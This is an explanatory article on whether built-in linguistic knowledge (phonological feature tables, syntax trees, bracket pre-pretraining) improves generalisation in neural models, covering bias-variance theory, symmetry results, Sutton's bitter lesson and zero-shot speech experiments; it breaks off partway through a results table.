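# Linguistic structure as an inductive bias: when expert knowledge of language improves generalisation in learned representations

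## What a linguistic prior is and how it enters a learned representation

A linguistic prior is expert knowledge about language that a designer builds into a machine-learning model instead of leaving the model to extract it from data. Linguists have long described speech sounds by their properties, sentences by trees and languages by their grammatical type. The models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Designers add linguistic priors mainly in the hope of better generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on sounds, sentences or languages that were not in the training examples. This sometimes works, but sometimes an equally elaborate but meaningless addition does just as well.

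For example, one network might receive the first sound of "bat" as an arbitrary symbol, say number 17 in a list. The numbers are only labels, so sound 17 is no more similar to 18 than to 40. Another network might receive the same sound described as voiced (the vocal folds vibrate), bilabial (both lips close) and a stop (the closure blocks the air). In this description, *b* differs from *p* only in voicing, as *d* does from *t*.

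This matters when a sound was absent from training. Suppose the training speech had *p*, *t* and *d* but no *b*. Let f(x) be the list of property values of a sound x. Because *b* differs from *p* only in voicing, as *d* does from *t*, f(b) = f(p) + f(d) − f(t). If the first layer of the network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights W, then Wf(b) = Wf(p) + Wf(d) − Wf(t), so the vector for the unknown sound follows from three that training has already shaped. The symbol-based network has only an untrained row of random numbers for *b*. Staib, Teh and colleagues (2020), in *Phonological Features for 0-shot Multilingual Speech Synthesis*, set up this comparison in a speech synthesiser, between 60 yes-or-no properties and a random vector for each unseen sound.

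A network can also learn such structure by itself, which can make a correct prior redundant. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, found that the same arithmetic held approximately in models trained on unlabelled English speech, though its reliability varied a good deal between models.

### Inductive bias, hard and soft

A network's representations are the vectors it uses to encode sounds, words or sentences. Many different settings of the weights, and so many different representations, will fit any given training set equally well. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it settle on one of them. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe it as a priority among solutions that does not depend on the observed data. They say it can lie in a prior probability distribution, a penalty term added during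 training, or the architecture itself.

Every learner has some inductive bias. A linguistic prior is an inductive bias that someone deliberately builds in from an expert description of language. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) similarly requires prior knowledge of any kind to exist beforehand, to be separate from the training data, and to be explicitly integrated by the designer. Grammar that a network learns from its training text therefore does not count as a linguistic prior.

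A hard prior rules some solutions out, while a soft prior only makes them less likely, so data can overrule it. A hard rule that verbs precede objects would give zero probability to any sentence with the opposite order, however many the training text contained. A soft version would give such sentences a lower probability, which enough counterexamples would raise. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls hard priors "restriction biases" and prefers soft ones on theoretical grounds. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the same model can have hard priors about some things and soft priors about others.

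### The descriptions themselves

Phonology, the study of sound systems, supplies the linguistic knowledge that is closest to a table in form. A phone is a speech sound as a physical type, written in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) between square brackets. A phoneme, written between slashes, is a category of sound that distinguishes words in a particular language. English speakers release a puff of air after the *p* in "pin" but not in "spin", so the two sounds are different phones but the same phoneme. Phonological features are properties that many sounds share, such as being voiced or nasal. They are called articulatory features when they are defined by how the mouth and throat make the sound. *PanPhon* (Mortensen, Littell and colleagues, 2016) provides the table that much of the speech research uses. It gives each of 5,395 IPA symbols a value of plus, minus or zero on 21 features.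 The paper compares a model that treats sounds as indivisible to a musician who treats chords as unanalysable units.

Turkish shows why the features that make up a sound matter. The plural of *ip* ("rope") is *ip-ler*, and the plural of *kız* ("girl") is *kız-lar*. A learner who sees only letters must memorise which vowels go with which ending. A learner who sees features needs only one rule, that the ending's vowel agrees with the preceding vowel on whether the tongue is back. The feature set behind PanPhon goes back to Chomsky and Halle's *Sound Pattern of English* (1968), which assumed that all languages share one inventory of features. *PWESuite* (2023) notes evidence that languages may each develop their own features, but argues from its results that PanPhon's feature table is useful anyway.

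Word segmentation is a more basic kind of knowledge. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Ueberla, 1994) gives the example of "youth in Asia" and "euthanasia", which are easy to confuse because speakers leave no silence between words. An expert description marks where the word boundaries fall.

The standard description of a sentence's structure is the constituency tree, which groups words into nested phrases. In "Write an essay quickly", "an" and "essay" form a phrase, "write" combines with that phrase, and "quickly" modifies "write an essay", which gives ((Write (an essay)) quickly).

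Languages have typological features, the traits by which linguists classify them, such as whether the verb comes before its object, as in English, or after it, as in Japanese. These features can affect transfer between languages. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which a multilingual model adapted on English examples did well across scripts but had systematic trouble with language pairs that differ in word order, such as English and Japanese.

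### Five routes into a model

*Input vectors.* The designer replaces arbitrary symbols with descriptions, as in the *b* example. The network must still learn what each feature sounds like and how much it matters, and its later layers may not make good use of the resemblances between sounds. Two sounds with identical descriptions become the same input, and no amount of data can then separate them. *MauBERT* (Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues, 2025) merged all symbols that had the same values in a later version of PanPhon, which reduced the number of symbols from 6,367 to 3,293.

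*Prediction targets.* The input stays raw, and the network is trained to predict linguistic structure. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues continued training HuBERT, a speech model pretrained on English audio, on 55 languages. One version was trained to predict the features of each short stretch of sound, and the other to predict the phone. Training on features pushes the network to make them recoverable from its representations, but it does not dictate where they sit or what else the representations contain. The designer can make the final step more rigid. The recogniser in *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) scores each feature and then outputs the phone in the table that best matches the scores. That last step has no learned parameters, and it lets the system output phones that no training example contained. Targets can also be trees, as in a syntactic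 language model, which learns to produce a sentence together with the brackets of its tree.

*Architecture.* A designer can also build the description into the computation. Tree-structured networks, which *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017) examines, build a sentence's vector by following its tree. For "write an essay quickly", they combine "an" with "essay", then add "write", then "quickly". The tree fixes this order, so training determines only how to combine the vectors. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a step called attention updates each word's vector using the vectors of other words. An attention mask can block this step between words that the tree does not connect. These are the hardest priors in common use. Any mistake by the parser, the program that supplies the tree, goes straight into the computation.

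A designer can introduce a linguistic prior without changing the network's architecture, by training it on artificial data first. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained language models on sequences of matched brackets, and then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. In one bracket language the pairs had to nest, like phrases inside phrases (computer scientists call this a Dyck language). In another they could cross, as in a Shuffle-Dyck language. Researchers call a short phase of this kind before ordinary training pre-pretraining. The brackets contain a type of dependency, but no words and no grammar of any particular language. They affect the final model only by setting the starting weights for later training, which can overwrite them.

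*Text in a prompt.* A user can paste a parse tree or a chapter of a grammar book into a trained language model's prompt and ask for a translation. This neither changes the model's weights nor forces it to follow the description. Whether the description has any effect depends on what the model learned in training about following such material.

### What counts as new

Out-of-distribution generalisation means correct behaviour on inputs of a kind absent from training, and "of a kind" hides at least four different things.

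The first is a new language. Researchers call a test zero-shot if the model had no training examples for that language or task. This can be hard to guarantee. Three of the large multilingual speech models that Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues used for comparison had already been trained on all five development-test languages. A new language may also consist mostly of familiar sounds. German has 14 sounds that were missing from Staib and colleagues' English training data, but on average those made up only two to three per cent of the sounds in their German test sentences. A good score on those sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle new sounds.

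A new sound is easier to handle if each of its features occurred somewhere in training, because the arithmetic from the *b* example then applies. That arithmetic fails when a feature is new. For example, Staib and colleagues' English-only synthesiser turned a trill into a stop.

The usual test for sentences is COGS, a collection of artificial English sentences that Kim and Linzen published in 2020. A model must translate each sentence into a logical formula. Most of the tests combine known parts in new ways, for instance by using a noun as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) dismisses the ability to handle these combinations as "smart template filling". Other tests nest phrases three to twelve levels deep, while the training sentences nest them at most two deep, according to *Simple and effective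 data augmentation for compositional generalization* (2024). *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations* (2023) gives the example "Olivia mentioned that James saw that Emma admired that the dog slept". Only 3 of the 21 COGS categories involve new structure, which is why a successor called SLOG added 17 more, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026).

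It makes little sense to ask whether a linguistic prior "improves generalisation" without saying to what. For example, a table of phonological features has no bearing on how deeply clauses are nested, and a syntax tree has no bearing on trills.

### Why familiar data cannot settle it

The traditional way to test a machine learning model is to set aside a random part of the data before training. The held-out examples are new, but they come from the same source and have the same quirks, so a model that has learned a shortcut based on those quirks will still pass.

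McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that models with similar scores on familiar data can differ widely on new kinds of sentence pairs. Their task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. A model can take the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, but this fails for pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". They adapted a pretrained language model, BERT, to the task 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data from the familiar source, but their scores on pairs with the subject and object swapped ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

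The first set of scores did not predict the second. The training data did not determine whether a model learned the shortcut or the grammar, and BERT's inductive bias was too weak to determine it either, so the outcome depended on chance. McCoy and colleagues concluded that stronger inductive biases might be needed to reduce the variation, which is among the most direct experimental arguments for linguistic priors. A prior could therefore be useful even if it did not change the first set of scores.

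### The controls a fair test needs

Even a gain on the right kind of new input does not show that the linguistic knowledge caused it. Adding a prior usually also means using longer inputs, more annotation or extra training, any of which might help without the prior.

The most informative control is scrambled structure, which keeps the machinery but replaces the expert's description with a meaningless one of the same form. For trees, this means grouping the words mechanically from the left, as in (((Write an) essay) quickly), or from the right. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) did this with tree-structured networks in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, and the trivial trees did about as well as real parses, or better, on all ten tasks. *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models* (2025) ran the same sort of check on models that write out their trees, and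 there the dummy trees led to clearly worse grammar scores. Both results can hold, since the models and tasks differ, but each shows that the control can change the conclusion. For artificial data, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky compared their bracket languages with random tokens and with simple repetition, which separates the effect of the structure from the effect of any earlier training. They also matched the distances between paired brackets so that crossing and nesting differed in little else.

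A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, the unit of text it processes, so adding brackets also adds computation. Dummy trees control for this because a binary tree over n words always has n − 1 pairs of brackets, whatever its shape. Another solution is to insert pause tokens, which are learned symbols that give the model the same extra steps but carry no meaning. A comparison is compute-matched when both sides use the same total amount of computation.

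The control for equal labels measures what the annotation would have achieved without the theory. The two versions of MauBERT, one trained on phone labels and the other on feature labels, are a good example because the feature labels are derived from the phone labels by table lookup. Both versions therefore learn from the same 788 hours of annotated speech, so a difference between them reflects the form of the target. A comparison with the original HuBERT would mix the benefit of features with the benefit of the labelled speech.

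Finally, a test needs several random seeds, the numbers that fix the initial weights and the order of the data. It also matters which stage of training the researchers repeat. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) found that models from separate pretraining runs disagreed more than models from a single run did, and that the gap widened on out-of-distribution tests. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky repeated only the later training on real text, five times, so we don't know what a second run on the brackets would have given. Repeating every stage takes a lot of compute, but the effects are often small enough to need it. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured the effect of bracket training on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a minimally different ungrammatical one. In one configuration, the effect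 ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points over three seeds, while the models without bracket training varied by 1.6 points among themselves.

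## Why a built-in assumption helps or hurts: the theory

### No learner works without some bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner needs some bias to go beyond its examples, and David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems later gave the argument a mathematical form. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with a learner who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days, there are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting from the past. Each rule is right on all three days in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one. It makes one mistake in three of the other six histories and two mistakes in the remaining three. If all eight histories are equally likely, a rule that expects tomorrow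 to resemble today does no better than a rule that expects the opposite.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version for tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. Loosely put, for any two learning algorithms, the first does better than the second on new inputs in as many problems as it does worse. But with squared error, which the calculations below use, Wolpert found that some algorithms have an advantage before anyone knows what the problem is.

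The theorems show that a learner needs some bias, but they give no particular reason to choose a linguistic one. They apply equally to a bias towards nested phrases and to an arbitrary bias, such as one towards sentences with a prime number of words. A neural network with random starting weights also has plenty of bias already, without a linguistic prior.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also object to treating all histories as equally likely, because doing so assumes that learning is impossible. Even after a thousand tasty breakfasts, the next would be as likely to be bad as good. They accept a weaker claim, that any algorithm that uses only data will fail in some situation where another algorithm would succeed. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) goes further and argues that real problems share a lot of structure, so a general preference for simple solutions may be enough.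 If that is right, a network might do well on language without any help from linguists. Whether it does depends on how accurate the linguists' description of language is and how much data the network has.

### The trade-off in numbers

Suppose a model must learn d unknown numbers, such as the typical durations of 100 speech sounds, from n observations. Each observation measures all d numbers with noise of variance σ². Averaging the observations leaves an expected squared error of σ²/n on each number, so the total error is dσ²/n.

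Now suppose an expert claims that 20 feature values determine all 100 durations. The model then has only k = 20 numbers to estimate, and the cost of noise falls to kσ²/n. But the expert may not be exactly right. Let δ² be the squared distance between the true durations and the closest set of durations that the claim allows. However much data the model sees, it can't get closer than that, so its total error is kσ²/n + δ². The restriction gives the lower error as long as

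kσ²/n + δ² < dσ²/n, which is the same as n < (d − k)σ²/δ².

With d = 100, k = 20, σ² = 1 and δ² = 0.1, the limit is 800 observations. The slightly wrong theory gives better estimates than the data alone when there are fewer observations than that, and worse estimates when there are more. If δ² were 100, the limit would be 0.8, and the restriction would make the estimates worse from the first observation.

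A soft prior avoids having to choose by keeping all 100 numbers free but pulling the estimates towards what the expert claims. If the prior counts as much as m observations, its weight in the estimate is m/(m + n), which is one half when n = m and goes to zero as n grows. In the 80 directions that the expert rules out, the error is (m/(m + n))²δ² from the pull plus (n/(m + n))²(d − k)σ²/n from noise. The table gives the total error for the same example, with m = 800.

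| Observations | No prior | Hard prior | Soft prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.289 |
| 800 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.009 |

The soft prior has the lowest error in every row, but the comparison favours it because its strength of 800 is the best possible choice here. Finding that value requires knowing how wrong the expert is. A prior worth 100,000 observations would still have an error of 0.085 after 10,000 observations, so it would behave much like a hard prior.

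Even a correct prior helps less as data accumulate. When δ² = 0, its advantage is (d − k)σ²/n, which in the example is 0.8 at 100 observations and 0.008 at 10,000. A prior can therefore be correct even if its benefit shrinks with more data.

### Exact results from symmetry

Most exact results on built-in assumptions concern symmetries. A symmetry is a rule that some change to the input doesn't affect the right answer, or changes it in a predictable way. For example, a picture of a cat still shows a cat when shifted to the left. The feature arithmetic for *b* relies on a similar assumption, that adding voicing has the same effect wherever the mouth makes the closure.

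Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, calculated the benefit of a correct symmetry in linear regression. They compared an ordinary least-squares fit with the same fit averaged over the symmetry. If n > d + 1, averaging reduces the expected error by σ²a/(n − d − 1), where a is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes. For large n this is nearly the same as the (d − k)σ²/n above. Assuming that the order of 100 inputs makes no difference removes 99 dimensions, but assuming that the sign of one input makes no difference removes only one. The same should hold for language, where an assumption can be true but rule out too little to help. The proof assumes that the target is linear and obeys the symmetry exactly, and that the inputs follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

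Real data seldom obey a symmetry exactly, as *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) points out. In *The Symmetry Budget*, Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026) therefore made a symmetry fail by a known amount, ε, and measured where the crossover falls. Their models mapped 12 numbers to 12 others. A free model learned 144 weights, and a model with the symmetry built in learned 12. With 132 for d − k and ε² for δ², the formula derived above predicts a crossover at 3,300 examples when ε = 0.1, and the measured value was 3,357. At ε = 0.4 the prediction was 206 and the measured value was 224. The prediction was worst at ε = 0.8, where it was 52 and the measured value was 70, because the formula leaves out a term that matters when n is small.

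In a further check with small nonlinear networks at ε = 0.4, the constrained network had the lower error with 800 examples (0.024 against 0.032) but the higher error with 3,200 (0.023 against 0.011). These results support the direction of the effect, though not the exact formula.

Mohammad and colleagues proved that when a symmetry is partly broken and the deviations from it have no pattern of their own, a partial constraint, such as tying some of the weights but not others, is never the best choice. When the deviations did have a pattern, the best model was fully constrained with up to about 50 examples, partly constrained with about 80 to 2,500, and unconstrained from about 5,000. Linguistic descriptions are probably closer to the patterned case. For instance, if a feature table is accurate for consonants but poor for vowels, it makes sense to keep only the part for consonants.

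### The case for soft priors

Wilson illustrates his preference for soft priors with curve fitting. A designer could allow only simple curves (polynomials of degree 2), or allow complicated ones (degree 15) with a penalty that grows with each higher power. In his tests on three curves of different complexity, the penalised model did at least as well as the alternatives at every data size. He also cites work on residual pathway priors, which add an unconstrained route alongside a constrained one in a network and favour the constrained route. These did about as well as hard constraints when a symmetry was exact, and much better when it was approximate or absent.

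The theory behind this is a bound on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. With high probability, the difference is at most

Δ√[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/q)) / 2n].

Here P(h) is the probability the prior gave solution h before training, Δ is the range of possible errors, and q is the accepted chance that the bound fails. A prior that makes the true solution a million times less likely adds about 14 to log(1/P(h)). If errors range from 0 to 1, this increase loosens the bound by at most 0.26 with 100 examples and by less than 0.003 with a million. A hard prior sets P(h) to zero for every solution it excludes, so log(1/P(h)) is infinite and more examples don't tighten the bound.

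But the bound covers only new examples from the same source as the training data. It gives no guarantee for sounds or sentence structures absent from that data, where people most often hope linguistic knowledge will help.

### Inputs that never occur in training

Voice onset time is the delay between the release of a stop consonant and the moment the vocal folds start to vibrate. Suppose that in a made-up language it averages 60 milliseconds for /p/, 70 for /t/ and 10 for /b/, and that the training data contain no /d/.

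As with *b* earlier, a model that treats sounds as unrelated symbols has no basis for estimating the delay for /d/. If features have additive effects, however, voicing lowers the delay by 50 ms, the difference between /p/ and /b/. Subtracting 50 ms from the delay for /t/ gives an estimate of 20 ms for /d/.

In the crossover formula, n is the number of relevant observations, which is zero for /d/. Ten thousand more hours of /p/, /t/ and /b/ wouldn't change this. So although a large training set makes the prior unnecessary for familiar sounds, it doesn't by itself do so for /d/.

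More data on the other three sounds don't correct the prior either. Suppose the true value for /d/ is 35 ms. If s² is the variance of a single measurement and the model has n measurements of each of the other three sounds, the expected squared error of its prediction is 3s²/n + 15². As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the prediction stays 15 ms off on average. In this case, predicting the average of the three known sounds, about 47 ms, would have been closer, at 12 ms off.

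If training had included all four sounds in equal numbers, the best additive fit would have missed each by only 3.75 ms. The additive rule could therefore look nearly right when tested on familiar sounds, even though its error on an unseen sound is four times as large.

With no measurements of /d/, a soft prior predicts the same 20 ms as a hard one, so the choice between them hardly matters until a language has some data for that sound. If the soft prior counts as four measurements, then four real measurements averaging 35 ms would move the estimate to 27.5 ms, and 36 with the same average would move it to 33.5 ms.

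Experiments with neural networks show that missing coverage can matter even when there is a lot of data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared networks that had rotational symmetry built in with unconstrained networks, using training data that covered only some rotations. Adding more data of the same kind did not bring the unconstrained networks up to the same score. Adding rotated copies of the examples did, although the networks' outputs still didn't follow the symmetry exactly. The rotated copies provide the same expert knowledge as the constraint, but through the training data. The built-in rule was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how a wrong one would affect a model.

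### When the constraint is wrong

The danger of a wrong description is an old concern. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, warned that a program with a fixed language for describing concepts may be unable to describe some concepts, and so unable to learn them.

In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) worked out how much error a wrong symmetry causes. They call a constraint correct for an input if the other inputs it treats as equivalent have the matching answer, incorrect if they don't, and extrinsic if those other inputs never occur. A single constraint can be all three for different inputs. For example, a rule that every voiced stop has a voiceless partner that behaves in the same way would be extrinsic for Arabic /b/, because Standard Arabic has no /p/.

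An incorrect constraint leaves an error that no amount of training can remove. If a model must give the same label to a set of inputs, the best it can do is choose the most common label and be wrong about the rest. For example, if a feature table gives two sounds identical descriptions and one of them makes up 60% of their combined occurrences, a model that receives only the descriptions will mislabel at least 40% of those occurrences. The proof puts no other limit on how powerful the model is, but it assumes that test data come from the same source as training data.

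Wang and colleagues tested this on printed digits with a network that had to give the same output when a digit was rotated or reflected. Such a network can't distinguish a 6 from an upside-down 9, so the theory predicts at most 50% accuracy on those two digits and 90% overall. The network scored 63% on 6, 76% on 9 and 92.5% overall, compared with 96.6% overall for an unconstrained network. The constrained network exceeded the predicted limits probably because a 9 is not exactly an inverted 6 in every font. It did about as well as the unconstrained network on most of the other digits, which shows that an average over all inputs can hide a serious failure on a few of them.

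The effect of extrinsic constraints is harder to predict. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggested that they might even help a network learn. Wang and colleagues later found a case where one hurt performance. A robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, but the constraint forced its network to mirror the robot's actions whenever the scene was mirrored. The network could tell left from right only by subtle differences in the grey of the work surface. The robot succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% when its network had no such constraint.

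These experiments compare a constraint with no constraint, but none includes a scrambled version of the constraint to isolate the effect of its content. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026) included one in a small exploratory study. Networks labelled points on a disc whose pattern repeated a fixed number of times around the circle. One network averaged its output over the correct rotations of each point. Another, with the same number of weights and the same computation, averaged over equally many rotations by the wrong angle. The network with the wrong rotations did worse than one with no constraint, so the benefit of the correct constraint came from its content.

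This makes it more puzzling that the scrambled trees tested by Shi and colleagues did about as well as real syntax trees. If syntax trees were a strong constraint with the right content, meaningless trees should have done harm. The most likely explanation is that neither kind of tree constrained the network much. If a network can pass the information it needs up through any tree, δ² is small for all of them, and linguistic accuracy makes little difference.

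Adly also found that an ordinary network exactly matched the constrained one if it was trained on rotated copies of the data and averaged its answers over rotated copies of each test point. The architecture therefore had no advantage over other ways of supplying the same knowledge.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in expert knowledge comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use ever more computation have overtaken methods built on human understanding. His examples include chess and Go, where large-scale search and learning beat programs that contained expert strategy. He also describes a 1970s speech recognition competition, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost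 to statistical systems that used more computation and less linguistics. Deep learning later used even more computation and even less linguistics.

Sutton describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build in knowledge and this "always helps in the short term". Later it stops helping or even gets in the way, and finally a method based on more computation overtakes it. He also argues that time spent encoding knowledge is time not spent on general methods, and that the encoded knowledge tends to make systems too complicated to scale well. He concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but thinks that in practice they usually do.

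The trade-off derived above supports much of this pattern for hard priors that are slightly wrong. Such a prior helps while data are scarce, but then its error levels off at δ² while the error of a free model keeps falling. The word "always" is too strong, though, because a prior that is wrong enough hurts from the start. The trade-off also doesn't imply that a correct prior, or a soft one of reasonable strength, will eventually hurt, only that it becomes less useful with more data.

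What large networks learn without help also supports Sutton. Vision transformers have no built-in rule that shifting a picture shifts the result, but Wilson cites a finding that they can end up following that rule more closely than networks designed around it. If networks can learn a symmetry this well from general training, they might also learn much of phonology and syntax.

One reply to Sutton is that his own examples include very successful built-in assumptions. He says that modern vision systems keep "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are assumptions about images. Yet later in the essay he lists symmetries among the things that researchers should not build in. More accurately, the surviving assumptions are few and general, and they take little computation. Linguistic priors vary a lot in how much computation they need. Bracket training adds none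 once it is over, whereas a parser must process every sentence.

The evidence on scaling is also mixed. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial on models with rotation built in, cites some studies in which exact symmetry seemed to hinder learning as data grew, and others in which it made better use of data. In some comparisons, training on rotated copies gave better results when data were scarce, while the built-in version improved faster as data increased. This is the opposite of what the simple derivation predicts, probably because the derivation assumes both models find their best possible fit, whereas changing a real network's architecture also changes how easily it trains. The tutorial concludes that blanket rules for or against built-in symmetry "seem unhelpful".

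The most important reply to Sutton, at least for language, is that computation and data are different. His argument depends on computation getting cheaper, but the crossover formula contains only the number of observations. In chess and Go, a program can turn computation into data by playing against itself. Nobody can do that for a language with ten hours of recordings, although transfer from related languages may partly make up for the shortage of data. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks more generally what range of problems Sutton's lesson holds for.

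The lesson seems hard to avoid for English text, because n is enormous and any fixed error in a prior will eventually show. Experiments with billion-parameter syntactic language models, and with bracket training whose gains fade as the amount of real text grows, test this fairly directly. For a sound, construction or language missing from the training data, the formula gives no reason to expect that scale alone will help. A general learner may still do well there, but only if its own biases, or what it has learned from other languages, happen to suit the missing case.

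## Phonological features for languages a speech model has not heard

### How the table describes a missing sound

In PanPhon's feature table, the row for *b* has a plus for voice and labial, a minus for nasal and a zero for tense. Most columns describe what the tongue, lips or vocal folds do. A few mark broader classes, such as sonorants, which include vowels, nasals and sounds like *l*. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues explain that a zero can mean either that the feature does not apply to the sound, as with stridency (a hissing quality) and vowels, or that its value depends on the neighbouring sounds, as tongue height does for *r*.

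The zeros mean "does not apply", and they are hard to represent in a network, which needs numbers. *ArtNet* (Hu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) codes plus as 1, minus as −1 and zero as 0, which puts "does not apply" halfway between yes and no. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues instead leave the zeros out of training, so the network is not penalised for whatever it outputs for those features.

Most varieties of English lack the vowel of French *tu*, written [y] in the IPA. Speakers make it by holding the tongue high and forward, as in "see", and rounding the lips, as in "too". The row for [y] therefore has a plus for high, a minus for back and a plus for round. English vowels have all of these values, but not in this combination. A recogniser that has learned from English to detect the three features separately can in principle identify [y] from its row, and a synthesiser can take the row as input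 and attempt the sound. Both depend on each feature having much the same effect in any combination, as does the arithmetic for *b*.

### The first zero-shot systems

In *Towards Zero-shot Learning for Automatic Phonemic Transcription* (2020), Li, Dalmia and colleagues built a recogniser of this kind for languages with no recordings or text. They found existing tables of articulatory attributes too coarse, so they assigned their own attributes to each phoneme.

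Their network turns each short stretch of sound into a vector h. A trained matrix V turns h into one score per attribute. A fixed table S, with a 1 wherever a phoneme has an attribute and a 0 elsewhere, then adds up the scores of each phoneme's attributes, so the phoneme scores are SVh. For a new language, the researchers replace S with a table of that language's phonemes and change nothing else.

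For example, suppose a stretch of speech scores 3 for bilabial, 2 for voiced, 2 for fricative (made through a narrow gap, so that the air hisses) and −1 for stop. /b/ scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and /β/, a sound like *b* with the lips not quite closed, scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The model would output /β/, which has the higher score, even if no training language had it.

Li and colleagues trained on 13 languages and tested on seven others. Their baseline was the same kind of network with an ordinary output for each of the 131 phonemes in the training languages. They measured the phoneme error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra phonemes as a percentage of the phonemes in the correct transcript. Using attributes lowered the average error rate from 66.9% to 59.2%.

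The error on phonemes absent from training fell from 100% to 89.8%. The baseline was bound to score 100% because it had no output for those phonemes. The attribute model got some of them right, but far too few for practical use, as the paper acknowledges. The error also varied a lot between languages. It was 58% for Spanish and 100% for German, although each language had only two unseen phonemes.

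Error on familiar phonemes also fell, from 64.2% to 57.0%, and since they make up most of the speech, they account for most of the overall gain. Tagalog had no unseen phonemes, yet its error fell from 60.7% to 57.0%. One likely reason is that a rare phoneme can benefit from training on others that share its attributes. Consistent with this, the advantage over the baseline grew from 5.0 to 9.3 points as Li and colleagues added training languages.

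Another possible reason is that the new table S contains only the phonemes of the language under test, whereas the baseline had to choose among all 131. Knowing which sounds a language uses is useful even to a recogniser without attributes. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of the attributes.

Staib and colleagues tested phonological features in the other direction, from text to speech. They trained a synthesiser on English alone, or on English and Mexican Spanish, and had it read German sentences. One version used random vectors for missing sounds, and in another an expert replaced each missing sound with the closest known one. Native listeners then typed what they heard.

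Features made the German clearly easier to understand than random vectors did. They beat the expert's substitutions only after training on both languages, and by a smaller margin. When the researchers listened informally, most of the missing sounds had come out as a neighbouring sound that the synthesiser could already produce. Features had therefore mostly automated the expert's choice of substitute and had seldom produced a new sound. The German also had a strong English accent, which may be why listeners showed no clear preference between versions. Features did not measurably harm the English.

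### The same labels with and without features

In both of these experiments, the feature system had something its baseline lacked. MauBERT allows a closer comparison because its two versions learn from the same labelled speech. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues added the same recurrent layers to HuBERT in both versions, and trained one to predict 22 features and the other to predict the phone.

In the feature version, a small extra network converts the model's 22 outputs into a phone. The training signal from this network does not flow back into the rest of the model, so only the features shape its representations. For the phone version, the researchers look up the predicted phone's features in PanPhon.

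Phone labels also draw on expert knowledge, since linguists devised the IPA and pronunciation dictionaries supplied the phones for each recording. Using one symbol across languages also trains the network to treat the *m* of Basque and the *m* of Bengali as the same sound. The comparison therefore measures only the added effect of breaking phones down into features.

| | Features correct | Phones correct | Phone error rate |
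|---|---|---|---|
| Training languages, feature version | 95.60% | 82.35% | 30.64% |
| Training languages, phone version | 92.72% | 82.72% | 28.69% |
| New languages, feature version | 92.35% | 66.74% | 50.46% |
| New languages, phone version | 88.57% | 67.15% | 48.38% |

The new languages are Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian. As expected, each version does better on the kind of target it learned to predict. The phone version's phone error is 1.95 points lower than the feature version's on the training languages and 2.08 points lower on the new ones. If features helped a model generalise, this gap should be smaller on the new languages.

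The phone error rate may put the feature version at a disadvantage, because that version has to reduce everything to 22 numbers before it identifies a phone. The ABX test avoids this problem by comparing the representations directly. It takes two recordings of the same sound, A and X, and one of a different sound, B. The model makes an error if its vectors for X are closer to those for B than to those for A. Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues ran the test on the five languages above, which they also used to choose settings, and on English, French, Mandarin, German and Wolof.

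| Model | Training speech | ABX error, development languages | ABX error, test languages |
|---|---|---|---|
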